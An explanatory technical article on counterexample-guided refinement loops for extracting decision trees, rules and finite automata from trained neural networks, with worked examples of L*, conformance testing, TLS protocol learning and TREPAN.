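# Counterexample-guided refinement of rules, trees and automata extracted from neural networks

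## What is a counterexample-guided refinement loop?

A counterexample-guided refinement loop is a procedure for building a readable stand-in for a trained neural network. The stand-in can be a set of if-then rules, a decision tree, an automaton or a short program. The procedure fits a first version, searches for an input on which the stand-in and the network give different outputs, corrects the stand-in, and searches again.

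The trained network is the *source network*, and the readable model is the *surrogate*. The surrogate in a given round is the *hypothesis*, and an input on which the hypothesis and the source network give different outputs is a *counterexample*. For networks that read strings, the surrogate is often a *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA), a machine with finitely many states that reads a string one symbol at a time. The current state and the symbol determine the next state, and the state the machine ends in determines whether it accepts or rejects the string. For example, a DFA with two states can accept exactly those strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s.

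People extract rules, trees and automata from neural networks because nobody can read a network's policy off its weights. Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that models a person can inspect make debugging, accountability and error detection easier. Da Silva and Yovine (2026) argue in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* that explanations of single predictions do little to characterise a model as a whole, and that one should extract a surrogate and reason about that instead. But a conclusion about the surrogate carries over to the network only where the two agree. Vidal and Ferry count surrogates among the explanations that people produce after training, and warn that these can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation.

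### What a fidelity score hides

The usual measure of agreement is *fidelity*, the share of inputs, under a stated distribution D, on which surrogate H and source network N give the same output:

fidelity = Pr[H(x) = N(x)], with x drawn from D.

In practice, D is usually the distribution that produced the test set. The comparison is with the network's outputs, not the true values. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates of regression networks that had high fidelity but predicted the data worse than a linear model fitted directly to it. Refinement loops aim to copy the network, and a close copy may still do the network's task poorly.

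A surrogate can agree with the network on a high percentage of inputs and still disagree on many. A network with 30 yes/no inputs has about 1.07 billion possible input combinations. A test set of 10,000 cases covers roughly one in 100,000 of them, and a surrogate with 99.9% fidelity under the uniform distribution still disagrees with the network on about a million.

Those disagreements can be more common for some kinds of input than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports fidelity gaps of 0 to 13.5% between subgroups of people for surrogate trees and additive models of a whole classifier.

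They can also lie just outside the test distribution. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers on balanced brackets with 20 bracket types and then simplified them. One simplification kept only four dimensions of the vectors used to compute attention. On sentences whose bracket pattern had occurred in training, the simplified model made nearly 100% of the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original still worked almost perfectly, but the simplified model deviated considerably from it. Another simplification did slightly better than the original on deeply nested brackets. The simplified models were still transformers, not rules or trees, but any surrogate with a good test score can differ from its original in the same way.

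One response is to measure the worst case instead of the average. In *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022) define the *maximum deviation* of a model from a reference model and search for the input that attains it. For a yes/no classifier, a single disagreement makes the maximum deviation as large as possible, so it doesn't measure how common disagreements are. A refinement loop also searches for a disagreement, but uses it to refine the extracted model.

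### The four steps

```
S ← starting inputs, each with the source network's output
H ← fit(S)                             # 1. fit
repeat:
    x ← search(H, N)                   # 2. search
    if the search yields no x: return H
    y ← N(x)                           # 3. label
    if H(x) ≠ y:
        add (x, y) to S
        H ← repair(H, S)               # 4. repair
```

Fitting is ordinary supervised learning, except that the labels come from the source network. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying decision trees about a model's decisions, trains its global surrogate tree on the classes the network predicts instead of the classes recorded in the data.

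The search proposes inputs on which the hypothesis looks likely to be wrong, and the network's label alone determines whether it is. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, ran a loop on a network that recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on its training and test sets. One counterexample was "25.net", which the network accepted although it is not an email address. Another was "@@y.net", which the network correctly rejected but the current hypothesis accepted. Only "25.net" exposes a fault in the network, but both strings are counterexamples because the hypothesis and the network disagreed on them, and a faithful surrogate has to reproduce the network's mistakes too.

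Repair can take two forms. A *local patch* changes the surrogate only near the counterexample, for example by adding an exception to one rule. A *global refit* rebuilds the whole surrogate from all the data collected so far.

### Membership and equivalence queries

The loop uses two kinds of query from learning theory, which go back to L\*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a DFA. A *membership query* returns the source network's output on one chosen input. An *equivalence query* checks whether the hypothesis matches the source network on every input, and returns a counterexample if it doesn't.

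Answering a membership query takes one run of the network. TREPAN, an early method for extracting trees, already relied on these queries. A network cannot answer an equivalence query, because it cannot take a DFA or tree as input, and none of its outputs means that such a model agrees with it on every input. Equivalence queries therefore need a separate procedure, the *counterexample oracle*, which may answer exactly or only approximately.

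Exact answers are mostly out of reach. For recurrent networks, which read strings symbol by symbol, Weiss and colleagues call the problem "likely to be intractable". Strings have no maximum length, so however many of them produce agreement, a longer one may not. With finitely many inputs one could in principle run through them all, but the number doubles with every yes/no input added. Looking inside the network does not remove the difficulty either: proving even simple properties of simple networks is NP-complete, as Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, note. (NP-complete problems have no known method that stays fast on all large instances.)

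*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which the target is a regular language, meaning one that some DFA recognises, so existing software can decide equivalence efficiently. The software builds a "difference" automaton that accepts exactly the strings on which the two languages differ, and any path to an accepting state gives a counterexample. Extraction from networks is hard because nobody can write the network down as a small finite machine.

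Even a perfect oracle does not guarantee quick progress. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which the target marks exactly one of n points as positive, and each hypothesis must do the same. A hostile oracle can answer every wrong guess by returning the guessed point with the label "negative". Each answer rules out only one candidate, so the learner may need n − 1 queries. This is an extreme case of patching, because every counterexample is true but teaches the learner about only one point. If the oracle instead picks at random between the two points where the hypothesis and target disagree, it reveals the target with probability one half each time, and the expected number of rounds no longer grows with n.

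### One round by hand

Suppose a lender's network takes two yes/no inputs, steady income and collateral, and approves only applicants who have both. The surrogate is a decision tree with one split. The starting data include every combination of inputs except steady income without collateral, so the only single split that fits the data is on income.

| Steady income | Collateral | Source network | Hypothesis (split on income) | In starting data |
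|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | reject | reject | yes |
| no | yes | reject | reject | yes |
| yes | yes | approve | approve | yes |
| yes | no | reject | **approve** | no |

The hypothesis has 100% fidelity on the starting data and 75% under the uniform distribution over all four inputs. The only input left to try is an applicant with income and no collateral. The hypothesis approves this applicant but the network rejects them, so this input is a counterexample.

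If the tree may grow, a local patch adds a second split, on collateral, below the "income: yes" branch, and the tree then matches the network on all four inputs. If the tree is limited to one split, refitting cannot succeed. A split on income fails for the applicant with income only, a split on collateral fails for the applicant with collateral only, and a tree that always rejects fails for the applicant with both. The loop can run forever, replacing one counterexample with another, and fidelity never exceeds 75%.

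The *realizable case* is when some surrogate of the permitted kind and size matches the source network exactly. This example is realizable with trees that have two splits, but not with trees that have only one.

### Two ancestors

One earlier form of the pattern, predating its use on neural networks, comes from model checking, which automatically checks a hardware or software design against a specification by exploring the states the design can reach. Real designs have too many states to explore, so engineers merge states into a smaller abstract model. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues made this merging automatic and self-correcting in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000).

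Their small example is a traffic light with the states red, green and yellow, and the specification requires that it always return to red. Merging green and yellow into one state "go" gives an abstract light that can stay at "go" forever, so the model checker reports a violation. The real light cannot do this, so the counterexample is *spurious*, and the method splits the abstract state that caused it. In each round of the loop, the model checker supplies a counterexample, a test against the real design shows whether it is spurious, and if it is, the abstraction is refined. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, which their earlier tools could not handle, the method found a subtle error after three refinement steps. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) still describes the method as starting with a very coarse abstraction and subdividing its states until the property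 can be proved.

The abstract model in this loop contains every behaviour of the real system and possibly more, so a specification that holds for the abstract model also holds for the real one. The loop can therefore stop long before the two are identical. Liu and colleagues keep this advantage when they apply the method to neural networks. They merge neurons so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's, and an upper limit proved for the smaller network therefore holds for the original. But their abstraction is still a neural network and no easier to read. Surrogate extraction lacks this advantage, because a decision tree fitted to a network's outputs can err in either direction, and a property proved for the tree may not hold for the network.

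The loop also has origins in program synthesis. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues let a programmer write a program with holes in it, together with a slow but correct reference version. One solver for Boolean formulas fills the holes so that the program is right on the inputs collected so far. Another solver checks the result against the reference on all inputs and, if they disagree, returns a counterexample, which the loop uses to refine the candidate program. With m input bits, the loop must terminate after at most 2^m counterexamples, because there are only 2^m possible inputs.

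The loop seldom reaches its worst case. On a benchmark error-detecting code with 32 input bits and 8,192 unknown bits, it finished after 511 rounds, although there were more than four billion possible inputs. Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, says this depends on an empirical hypothesis that a small set of inputs is enough to determine the solution for most such programs. One can construct programs that violate this hypothesis.

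Surrogate extraction resembles synthesis more than model checking, with the surrogate as the candidate program and the source network as the reference. In synthesis, the verifying solver can prove that the candidate and the reference agree on every input within its bounds, and the synthesizer reports when no way of filling the program's holes works. A refinement loop around a large network usually can't do either.

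### What "converged" can mean

When somebody reports that a loop has converged, the claim may be any of these:

- *Equality*: H(x) = N(x) for every possible input x.
- *Small error*: under a stated distribution, H and N disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
- *Silence*: the oracle found no further counterexample.

If a DFA equals the network, its error is small under every distribution, and the oracle returns no counterexamples, provided it checks each candidate against the network. But a DFA can have small error without equaling the network, since it can be wrong on every string longer than 1,000 symbols and still score almost perfectly under a distribution that hardly ever produces such strings.

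Failing to find a counterexample doesn't show that the hypothesis equals the network or has a small error, because the search may have been weak. On the email network, Weiss and colleagues gave random sampling 400 seconds, and it found no counterexample beyond the one they had supplied at the start. Their own search, which uses the network's internal states, found seven more. That search can also stop too early, because it ends when the hypothesis agrees with a simplified model of the network's states, which they say does not guarantee agreement with the network. In one of 54 extractions on random regular languages, the loop accepted a two-state DFA that turned out to be a poor match.

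An oracle's failure to find a counterexample is stronger evidence when the oracle comes with a guarantee. If the oracle tries every input, as in the lending example, and finds no counterexample, the surrogate and the source network agree on all inputs. If it instead draws enough independent random inputs from a fixed distribution, as da Silva and Yovine do, finding none gives a *PAC guarantee* (for "probably approximately correct"): with probability at least 1 − δ, the surrogate disagrees with the source network on at most a fraction ε of inputs from that distribution.

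The guarantee depends on how the inputs were chosen as well as how many there were. Da Silva and Yovine also record any string with mismatched brackets that the network accepts while their learner is running. One such string proves that no grammar of the kind they want to extract can match the network exactly. Finding none gives no bound on how often the network accepts such strings, because the strings tested were whichever ones came up as the learner ran.

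## What did automata learning on black-box software establish first?

Engineers ran this kind of loop on software long before it was applied to neural networks. They treated a program as a black box, sent it sequences of inputs, recorded the outputs and built an automaton from them. Their work relies on L\* and a proof that the loop ends whenever the target is a finite automaton. Their work also showed how much of the effort goes into finding a substitute for the equivalence query.

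### What L\* counts as a state

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) assumes a "minimally adequate teacher", one that answers both membership and equivalence queries. According to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw, membership queries alone are not enough, because infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of answers. Equivalence queries alone would be enough in principle, since one could propose every automaton in turn, but there are too many for this to be practical.

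L\* relies on the fact that once a DFA has read part of a string, only its current state affects the rest of the run. Two prefixes can therefore share a state if, for every continuation, the target accepts both extended strings or rejects both.

In the language of all strings of 0s and 1s in which the number of 1s is divisible by 3, the prefixes 1 and 1111 can share a state because the same continuations turn both into accepted strings. The prefixes 1 and 11 need different states, because appending a 1 to each gives 11, which the target rejects, and 111, which it accepts. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language is regular exactly when grouping prefixes by their accepted continuations produces finitely many groups, and the smallest DFA for the language has one state per group.

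Trying every continuation is impossible, so L\* starts with a very short list of them and adds more when a counterexample shows that the list is too short.

### The observation table

L\* stores the answers it receives in an *observation table*. Each row belongs to a prefix and each column to a suffix. A cell holds 1 if the target accepts the prefix followed by the suffix, and 0 otherwise. The *state rows* represent the states found so far. The *extension rows* are for each state's prefix plus one symbol, and they determine where the transitions lead.

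The table has to pass two checks before L\* can turn it into an automaton:

- *Closedness*: every extension row has the same entries as some state row. If one doesn't, its prefix leads to a state that the table is missing, and L\* makes it a state row.
- *Consistency*: if two state rows have the same entries, they still match after one appends the same symbol to both prefixes. If they don't, L\* adds a column for the suffix that separates them.

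The hypothesis then has one state for each distinct state row. It starts in the state for the empty prefix, ε. A state accepts if its row has a 1 in the ε column. When the hypothesis reads a symbol, it moves to the state whose row matches the corresponding extension row.

For the divisible-by-3 language, L\* begins with ε as its only prefix and its only suffix. The target accepts ε (zero is divisible by 3) and 0, but rejects 1. The row for 1 matches no state row, so the table is not closed, and 1 becomes a second state row:

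| Prefix | Kind of row | Suffix ε |
|---|---|---|
| ε | state | 1 |
| 1 | state | 0 |
| 0 | extension | 1 |
| 10 | extension | 0 |
| 11 | extension | 0 |

This table passes both checks and gives a hypothesis with two states. The hypothesis stays in its accepting state on 0 and moves permanently to its rejecting state on the first 1, so it accepts exactly the strings that contain no 1s. Suppose the equivalence query returns the counterexample 111, which the target accepts and the hypothesis rejects.

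Angluin's original algorithm adds every prefix of the counterexample as a state row, here 11 and 111. The rows for 1 and 11 then have the same entry, 0. But appending a 1 to each gives 11, which the target rejects, and 111, which it accepts. The table is inconsistent, and the suffix that separates the two rows is 1. Adding a column for it gives the next table, where 111 is back among the extension rows because its entries match those of ε:

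| Prefix | Kind of row | Suffix ε | Suffix 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | state | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | state | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | state | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | extension | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | extension | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | extension | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | extension | 1 | 0 |

The hypothesis is now a cycle of three states. Each 1 advances the automaton to the next state in the cycle, and each 0 leaves it in the same state. This automaton matches the target, so the second equivalence query returns no counterexample. With the smaller table, the whole run needs the target's output on only eleven different strings.

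### Finding the useful suffix

Adding every prefix of a long counterexample is wasteful. A counterexample of 1,000 symbols can add as many as 1,000 rows, although one well-chosen suffix is enough. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire showed how to find such a suffix with a few membership queries.

The method replaces the beginning of the counterexample by the prefix that represents the state the hypothesis has reached at that point, and then queries the resulting string. For 111 and the two-state hypothesis, the strings are these:

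| Symbols replaced | Representative of the state reached | Remaining suffix | String queried | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ε | 111 | 111 | accepts |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 111 | accepts |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 | rejects |
| 3 | 1 | ε | 1 | rejects |

The first line always gives the target's output on the counterexample, and the last line always gives the hypothesis's output. These differ, so the output must change between two consecutive lines. Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026), in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher*, call this place a *breaking point*. Here it lies between the second and third lines. In the hypothesis, 11 and 1 lead to the same state, but the remaining suffix, 1, separates them, so it becomes the new column.

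Binary search avoids querying every line. It tests the middle of the counterexample, keeps the half whose two ends give different answers, and repeats. About ten queries are enough for a counterexample of 1,000 symbols.

### Why the loop must end

If the smallest DFA for the target has n states, the table can never contain more than n distinct rows, because any two prefixes that lead to the same state of that DFA have identical rows, whatever the columns are.

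Every counterexample adds at least one state. The breaking point supplies a suffix that separates two prefixes the hypothesis had treated as one state, so the table is no longer closed and a new state row appears. The first hypothesis has at least one state, the second at least two, and so on. A hypothesis with n states cannot be wrong, because a counterexample to it would produce an (n + 1)th distinct row. L\* therefore proposes at most n − 1 wrong hypotheses before the correct one. In the example n is 3, which allows two wrong hypotheses, but the run produced only one because the first failed closedness check had already added a state without a counterexample.

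In L\*, a counterexample adds a state to the hypothesis, and the new state changes the hypothesis's output on infinitely many strings or at least prepares for such a change. This puts the learner in a much better position than in the hostile-oracle example of Braverman and colleagues, where each counterexample rules out just one candidate.

Refining the hypothesis does not always correct the counterexample straight away. University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* works through an example in which the target accepts a string of a's and b's if the number of b's leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The first hypothesis has one state and rejects everything. The counterexample bbb adds a second state, but the new hypothesis still rejects everything, so bbb remains a counterexample. Using it a second time leads to the correct four-state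 machine. A local patch would have corrected bbb at once but left other strings like it wrong.

The number of membership queries is also modest in theory. The Oxford notes give a bound that amounts to

n²(1 + s) + n log₂ m,

where s is the number of input symbols and m is the length of the longest counterexample. The first term counts the cells of the table and the second the binary searches. Long counterexamples hardly matter, but big machines do. With 3,410 states and 77 inputs, the size of a printer controller that engineers later learned, the first term is about 907 million.

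Later algorithms mostly fill fewer of those cells. TTT keeps its suffixes in a tree and places a new prefix by querying only the suffixes along one path, whereas L\* fills every column. TTT also replaces long suffixes taken from counterexamples with shorter ones. L# (pronounced "L sharp") replaces the table with a single tree of strings, called an observation tree, that stores all answers. Two points in the tree count as different states once some continuation has given conflicting answers. Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager (2026), in *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata*, say that an observation tree gives their variant more ways to make progress than a table of prefixes and suffixes. Fica and Otop (2025), in *Active Automata Learning with Advice*, think there is a limit to how far queries can be reduced, because singling out one DFA among exponentially many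 takes a minimum amount of information. All of these algorithms still need something to answer the equivalence query.

### Testing in place of the equivalence query

No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is equivalent to an automaton, as Fica and Otop note, so applications only approximate the equivalence query. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) suggested random sampling, which yields a PAC guarantee. Engineers mostly turned to *conformance testing*, an older discipline for checking whether a black-box system behaves like a given state machine. Budd and Angluin had already linked learning to testing in 1982, according to Rahman and Eisty's *Beyond Pass/Fail* (2025), by proposing that a set of tests is adequate if the model inferred from it is equivalent to the system.

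The classic technique is the W-method, which Chow published in 1978. Each test string has three parts:

1. a prefix that takes the hypothesis to one of its states,
2. a middle part, which runs through every possible sequence of up to k + 1 symbols,
3. a suffix from a set W that tells the hypothesis's states apart.

If the system has at most k more states than the hypothesis and agrees with it on all these tests, the two are equivalent. Up to k symbols are enough to get from a known state to any state missing from the hypothesis. One more symbol exercises each transition out of that state, and the suffix tests where the transition led.

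The two-state hypothesis for the divisible-by-3 language shows what happens when k is too small. The prefixes are ε and 1, and W needs only ε, since one state accepts and the other rejects. With k = 0 the tests are ε, 0, 1, 10 and 11, which are already in the first table, so the wrong hypothesis passes. The real machine has one more state than the hypothesis, so k = 1 is guaranteed to find the error. It produces eleven different strings, and only 101 exposes the disagreement.

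The cost lies in the middle part. The number of sequences of length k + 1 is the number of input symbols raised to the power k + 1:

| Input symbols | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 77 | 77 | 5,929 | 456,533 | about 35 million |
| 200 | 200 | 40,000 | 8 million | 1.6 billion |

The total number of tests is each of these figures multiplied by the number of states and by the number of suffixes in W. In *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used benchmarks with up to 200 inputs and could run methods of this kind only for k up to 2.

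Pellen and colleagues cite a result by Vaandrager and Melse that extends the guarantee to much larger systems, provided every state can be reached by going to a known state and then giving at most k further inputs. So the method fails on behaviour that takes many further inputs to reach, even in a fairly small system. De Ruiter and Poll (2015), in *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations*, admit that they would miss a backdoor that opens after someone sends the same message 100 times. With eight kinds of message, trying every sequence of 100 would take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ tests.

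Nor does the method supply k. Someone has to assume it, and if the assumption is wrong, passing every test proves nothing about equivalence.

### Internet servers

TLS is the protocol that secures most web connections. A TLS session starts with a handshake, in which client and server exchange messages in a prescribed order before any data flows. De Ruiter and Poll learned state machines from nine TLS implementations using LearnLib, a library with a modified version of L\*. A separate program translated symbols such as "ClientHello" into network packets and the replies back into symbols. The learned models were *Mealy machines*, which give an output on every transition instead of only accepting or rejecting at the end.

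They ran the W-method with k = 2 but stopped extending a test once the server closed the connection, because its output never changes after that. On one server, this cut the number of tests from 68,578 to 4,126 and the running time from over four hours to 27 minutes. The resulting model had nine states with or without the change.

These are some of their results for a smaller set of eight messages:

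| Server | States | Membership queries | Equivalence tests | Time (h:mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for Java 6.1.1 | 6 | 392 | 517 | 0:18 |
| GnuTLS 3.3.12 | 7 | 456 | 1,347 | 0:09 |
| Java Secure Socket Extension 1.8.0_25 | 9 | 584 | 2,458 | 0:41 |
| RSA BSAFE for C 4.0.4 | 9 | 584 | 26,353 | 8:16 |
| GnuTLS 3.3.8 | 12 | 1,370 | 5,613 | 0:45 |

The two nine-state servers took the same number of membership queries to learn, but RSA BSAFE for C needed more than ten times as many tests as the other because it leaves the connection open at the end of the protocol, so the shortcut did not help. In every row of the table, searching for counterexamples took more queries than building the hypotheses.

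The models were small enough to inspect by eye, and extra states or paths pointed to bugs. GnuTLS 3.3.8 had a "shadow" path through the handshake, which a client could enter by sending a heartbeat message (meant to keep a connection alive). The message emptied a buffer that the server needed to check the handshake's integrity. After the developers fixed this, the model shrank from twelve states to seven. In the Java implementation, a second path led to the exchange of data. A client could skip the message that announces the switch to encryption, and the server would then accept unencrypted data. De Ruiter and Poll found new security flaws in three of the nine implementations.

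OpenSSL did not fit the theory because it saved heartbeat requests that arrived during the handshake and answered them only afterwards. To predict its output, a model has to count the requests, and a finite automaton cannot count without limit. The two researchers described the learned models as infinite and had to remove heartbeat messages from the inputs. The n − 1 bound does not apply here because the number of states, n, is not finite. Each counterexample still adds a real state, but the refinement never finishes.

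### A printer controller

Smeenk, Moerman and colleagues (2015), in *Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software*, tackled a much larger software component, which manages the engine status in Océ printers and copiers. LearnLib was very good at constructing hypotheses, but it could not find counterexamples for some of the wrong ones. The researchers needed a new conformance-testing algorithm to get further.

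The final model had 3,410 states and 77 inputs, and learning it took around 60 million queries in total, according to Radboud University's benchmark record *Engine State Manager of Oce Printer*. The plain W-method would have been impractical at this size, because with k = 2, pairing each prefix with each of the longest middle parts already gives about 1.6 billion combinations.

Smeenk and colleagues also checked whether the loop had converged. They built a second model directly from the description used to develop the software and proved it equivalent to the learned model, which had thousands of states. The loop had therefore converged in the strict sense of equality, but running it alone could not have provided the proof, which depended on having a second description of the system.

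### Using a hypothesis before it is right

A hypothesis can help find bugs well before it is correct. In *black-box checking*, which Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed in 1999, a model checker compares each hypothesis with a specification as soon as the learner produces it. If the hypothesis violates the specification, the tester runs the input sequence that exposed the violation on the real system, much as Clarke and colleagues checked for spurious counterexamples. If the system also violates the specification, the tester has found a bug. Otherwise, the learner uses the sequence to improve the hypothesis. The tester turns to conformance testing only when the model checker finds no violation.

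Most later applications checked only the final model. Pellen and colleagues measured the drawbacks of this using 77 models of Bluetooth, SSH and DTLS software and of industrial controllers. The average number of states ranged from about 8 for the Bluetooth devices to 433 for the controllers, and the largest model had 3,966. The models had 310 known violations of their specifications. Black-box checking found 304 of them at least once over 50 runs with different random seeds, and 278 in an average run.

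Full learning also succeeded for 118 of the violations. For these, black-box checking needed on average 3% of the queries that full learning took, and never more than 53%. When it found a bug, the hypothesis had 17 states on average. For the largest controller, hypotheses with about 14 states were enough to reveal five violations.

Black-box checking saved few queries on the 43 fully learned models Pellen and colleagues looked at that satisfied at least one of their requirements. To finish on these, it needed on average 92% of the queries that ordinary learning did. A rough surrogate is often good enough for finding a fault, but finding none is informative only if the surrogate is close to complete.

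The experimenters stopped once a hypothesis was correct and skipped the last round of testing, which they could do because the systems under test were simulations of known models. They say that the number of tests one would otherwise run at that point is "always both finite and ultimately arbitrary". That last round can take up much of the total time. When an earlier team learned a model from a real SSH server, the job took two days, about half of which was spent testing the final hypothesis.

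### What carries over to networks

The algorithm carries over to neural networks almost unchanged. Membership queries are easier to run on a trained classifier than on a server, because there are no packets to translate and no timeouts. One TLS implementation, for example, needed 1.5 seconds per reply before its answers looked deterministic.

Half of the termination proof also applies to neural networks. If two prefixes have different rows, the network's outputs distinguish them, whether or not the network behaves as a finite automaton. Each state L\* adds therefore reflects a distinction the network makes, so L\* does more than patch the hypothesis. A hypothesis with 40 states proves that no DFA with fewer than 40 states can match the network exactly.

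The other half needs a finite and reasonably small n. Software often has one because people design it around a limited number of modes and stages. A recurrent network holds its memory in a list of numbers. With 100 numbers of 32 bits each, it has up to 2³²⁰⁰ internal configurations, which is finite but too large a bound to guarantee anything in practice. Training may still produce behaviour that needs only a few states, but one has to find that out by experiment. If it doesn't, learning an automaton from the network runs into the same problem as learning one from OpenSSL with heartbeats.

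Moving from software to neural networks causes more problems for conformance testing. An engineer who knows the protocol can argue that an implementation is unlikely to have more than two or three extra states, but it is hard to see what would justify a similar figure for a network. Large alphabets also make testing harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the W-method needs 2.5 billion middle parts even when it allows for only one extra state (k = 1). A network also has no design documents from which to build a second model, as Smeenk and colleagues did for the printer.

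The result on early bug-finding is more encouraging because it did not depend on a complete model. If an extracted automaton violates a requirement on some string and the network gives the same output on that string, then the network violates the requirement too, even if the automaton is inaccurate elsewhere.

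## How are rules and trees extracted by querying a network?

L\* tells states apart by what can follow a prefix, so it needs sequential inputs. Many networks instead take a fixed list of features, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and test results. The usual surrogates for these networks are if-then rules and decision trees. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treated extraction as a learning problem in which the network answers queries.

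Most earlier methods tested candidate rules one by one against the network. With n yes/no features there are 3ⁿ possible rules, because a rule can require each feature, require its absence or ignore it. Thirty features give about 206 trillion rules. Craven (1996) recounts in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* that some researchers limited the number of conditions per rule to keep the search manageable, and so missed any rule that needed more.

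### Rules grown from uncovered examples

The 1994 method starts with no rules and takes examples one at a time. If the network puts an example in a class and no rule for that class covers it, the example is a counterexample. The method turns it into a rule with one condition per feature, so the rule covers only that example. It then tries dropping the conditions one by one, and keeps the shorter rule only if the network gives the same class to every input it covers.

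A small network from Craven's thesis, with five yes/no inputs, illustrates the loop. It adds 6 if x₁ is true, 4 if x₂ is true and 4 if x₃ is true, gives x₄ no weight, subtracts 4 if x₅ is true, and always subtracts 9. It outputs "yes" if the total is above zero, which happens for 8 of the 32 possible inputs. An empty rule set, which outputs "no" for everything, therefore has 75% fidelity under the uniform distribution.

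Suppose the first example is 11110, meaning that only x₅ is false. The total is 5, so the network outputs "yes" and the rule set is wrong. The condition on x₁ has to stay, because without it the total can fall to −1. The condition on x₂ can go, because the total is still at least 1. After that x₃ has to stay, x₄ can go, and "not x₅" has to stay. Two more counterexamples complete the rule set:

| Counterexample | Rule after generalising | Inputs newly covered | Fidelity |
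|---|---|---|---|
| 11110 | x₁ and x₃ and not x₅ | 4 | 87.5% |
| 11000 | x₁ and x₂ and not x₅ | 2 | 93.75% |
| 11101 | x₁ and x₂ and x₃ | 2 | 100% |

Every rule agrees with the network on every input it covers, so later rounds never have to undo earlier ones, and fidelity never falls. If the examples eventually include every input, the loop ends with rules that match the network exactly. Such rules always exist for a network with yes/no inputs, because the rule set can be any size.

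But the rule set can become enormous. For example, if a network has 30 true-or-false inputs and outputs "yes" when an odd number of them are true, flipping any single input changes the output, so the method can never drop a condition from a rule. Each rule therefore covers only the counterexample that produced it, and the loop converges only after producing about 537 million rules, one for each combination of inputs that gives "yes".

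To drop a condition safely, the method has to know that the network agrees with the shorter rule on every input that rule covers, which amounts to an equivalence query on part of the input space. In a single-layer network, it can set each free feature to its least favourable value and check that one case. For networks with hidden layers, where this check does not suffice, Craven describes a method of Gallant's that passes ranges of activations through the layers. Gallant's method never accepts a false rule, but it rejects some true ones because it treats the hidden units as independent of one another. The accepted rules may therefore be narrower than necessary.

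Checking only a few inputs can produce a rule that is wrong on many others. Duch, in *Understanding the data*, summarises RULENEG, another rule extractor from 1994. It takes an example that the rules misclassify, flips its inputs one at a time, and keeps a condition only where the flip changes the network's output. For 11110, only flipping x₁ changes the output, so the new rule is "if x₁, then yes". This rule covers 16 inputs and is wrong on 8 of them. It corrects all 8 of the old errors but introduces 8 new ones, so fidelity is still 75%.

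### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik moved from rules to decision trees with TREPAN in 1995. The name stands for "trees parroting networks". As Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, explain, an ordinary tree learner runs short of data as it goes deeper, because every split divides the examples among more branches. TREPAN can make up the shortage by querying the network:

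1. The network labels the training examples.
2. TREPAN takes the leaf with the highest priority from a queue.
3. It chooses a split for this leaf, using the training examples that reach it and randomly drawn instances that the network labels.
4. It tests each of the two new leaves. A leaf that seems to contain only one class is finished, and any other joins the queue.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty or the tree reaches its size limit.

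TREPAN calculates the priority from two estimates:

priority(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)).

Reach is the share of all instances that arrive at node n, and TREPAN measures fidelity on those instances alone. Here are two invented nodes:

| Node | reach | fidelity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.020 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.08 × 0.40 = 0.032 |

TREPAN expands B first because it ranks nodes by the share of all instances that reach the node and get the wrong label there. Out of 10,000 instances, B accounts for 320 disagreements and A for 200, although A receives far more instances.

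This formula gives low priority to leaves that few instances reach. A leaf predicts the most common class among its instances, so with two classes it agrees with the network on at least half of them. If one instance in 1,000 reaches a leaf, that leaf's priority is at most 0.0005, however complicated the network's behaviour is there.

An instance reaches a node only if it satisfies the tests on the path from the root, so TREPAN draws only instances that satisfy them. It picks each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data. Craven considered drawing uniformly from the whole input space, but a small tree often cannot be faithful to the network everywhere, so he wanted it to be faithful where real cases occur. Because TREPAN draws each feature separately, it can produce impossible cases, such as a pregnant man. The version in Craven's thesis reduces this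 problem by re-estimating the distributions at a node when the data there differ significantly from the data higher in the tree.

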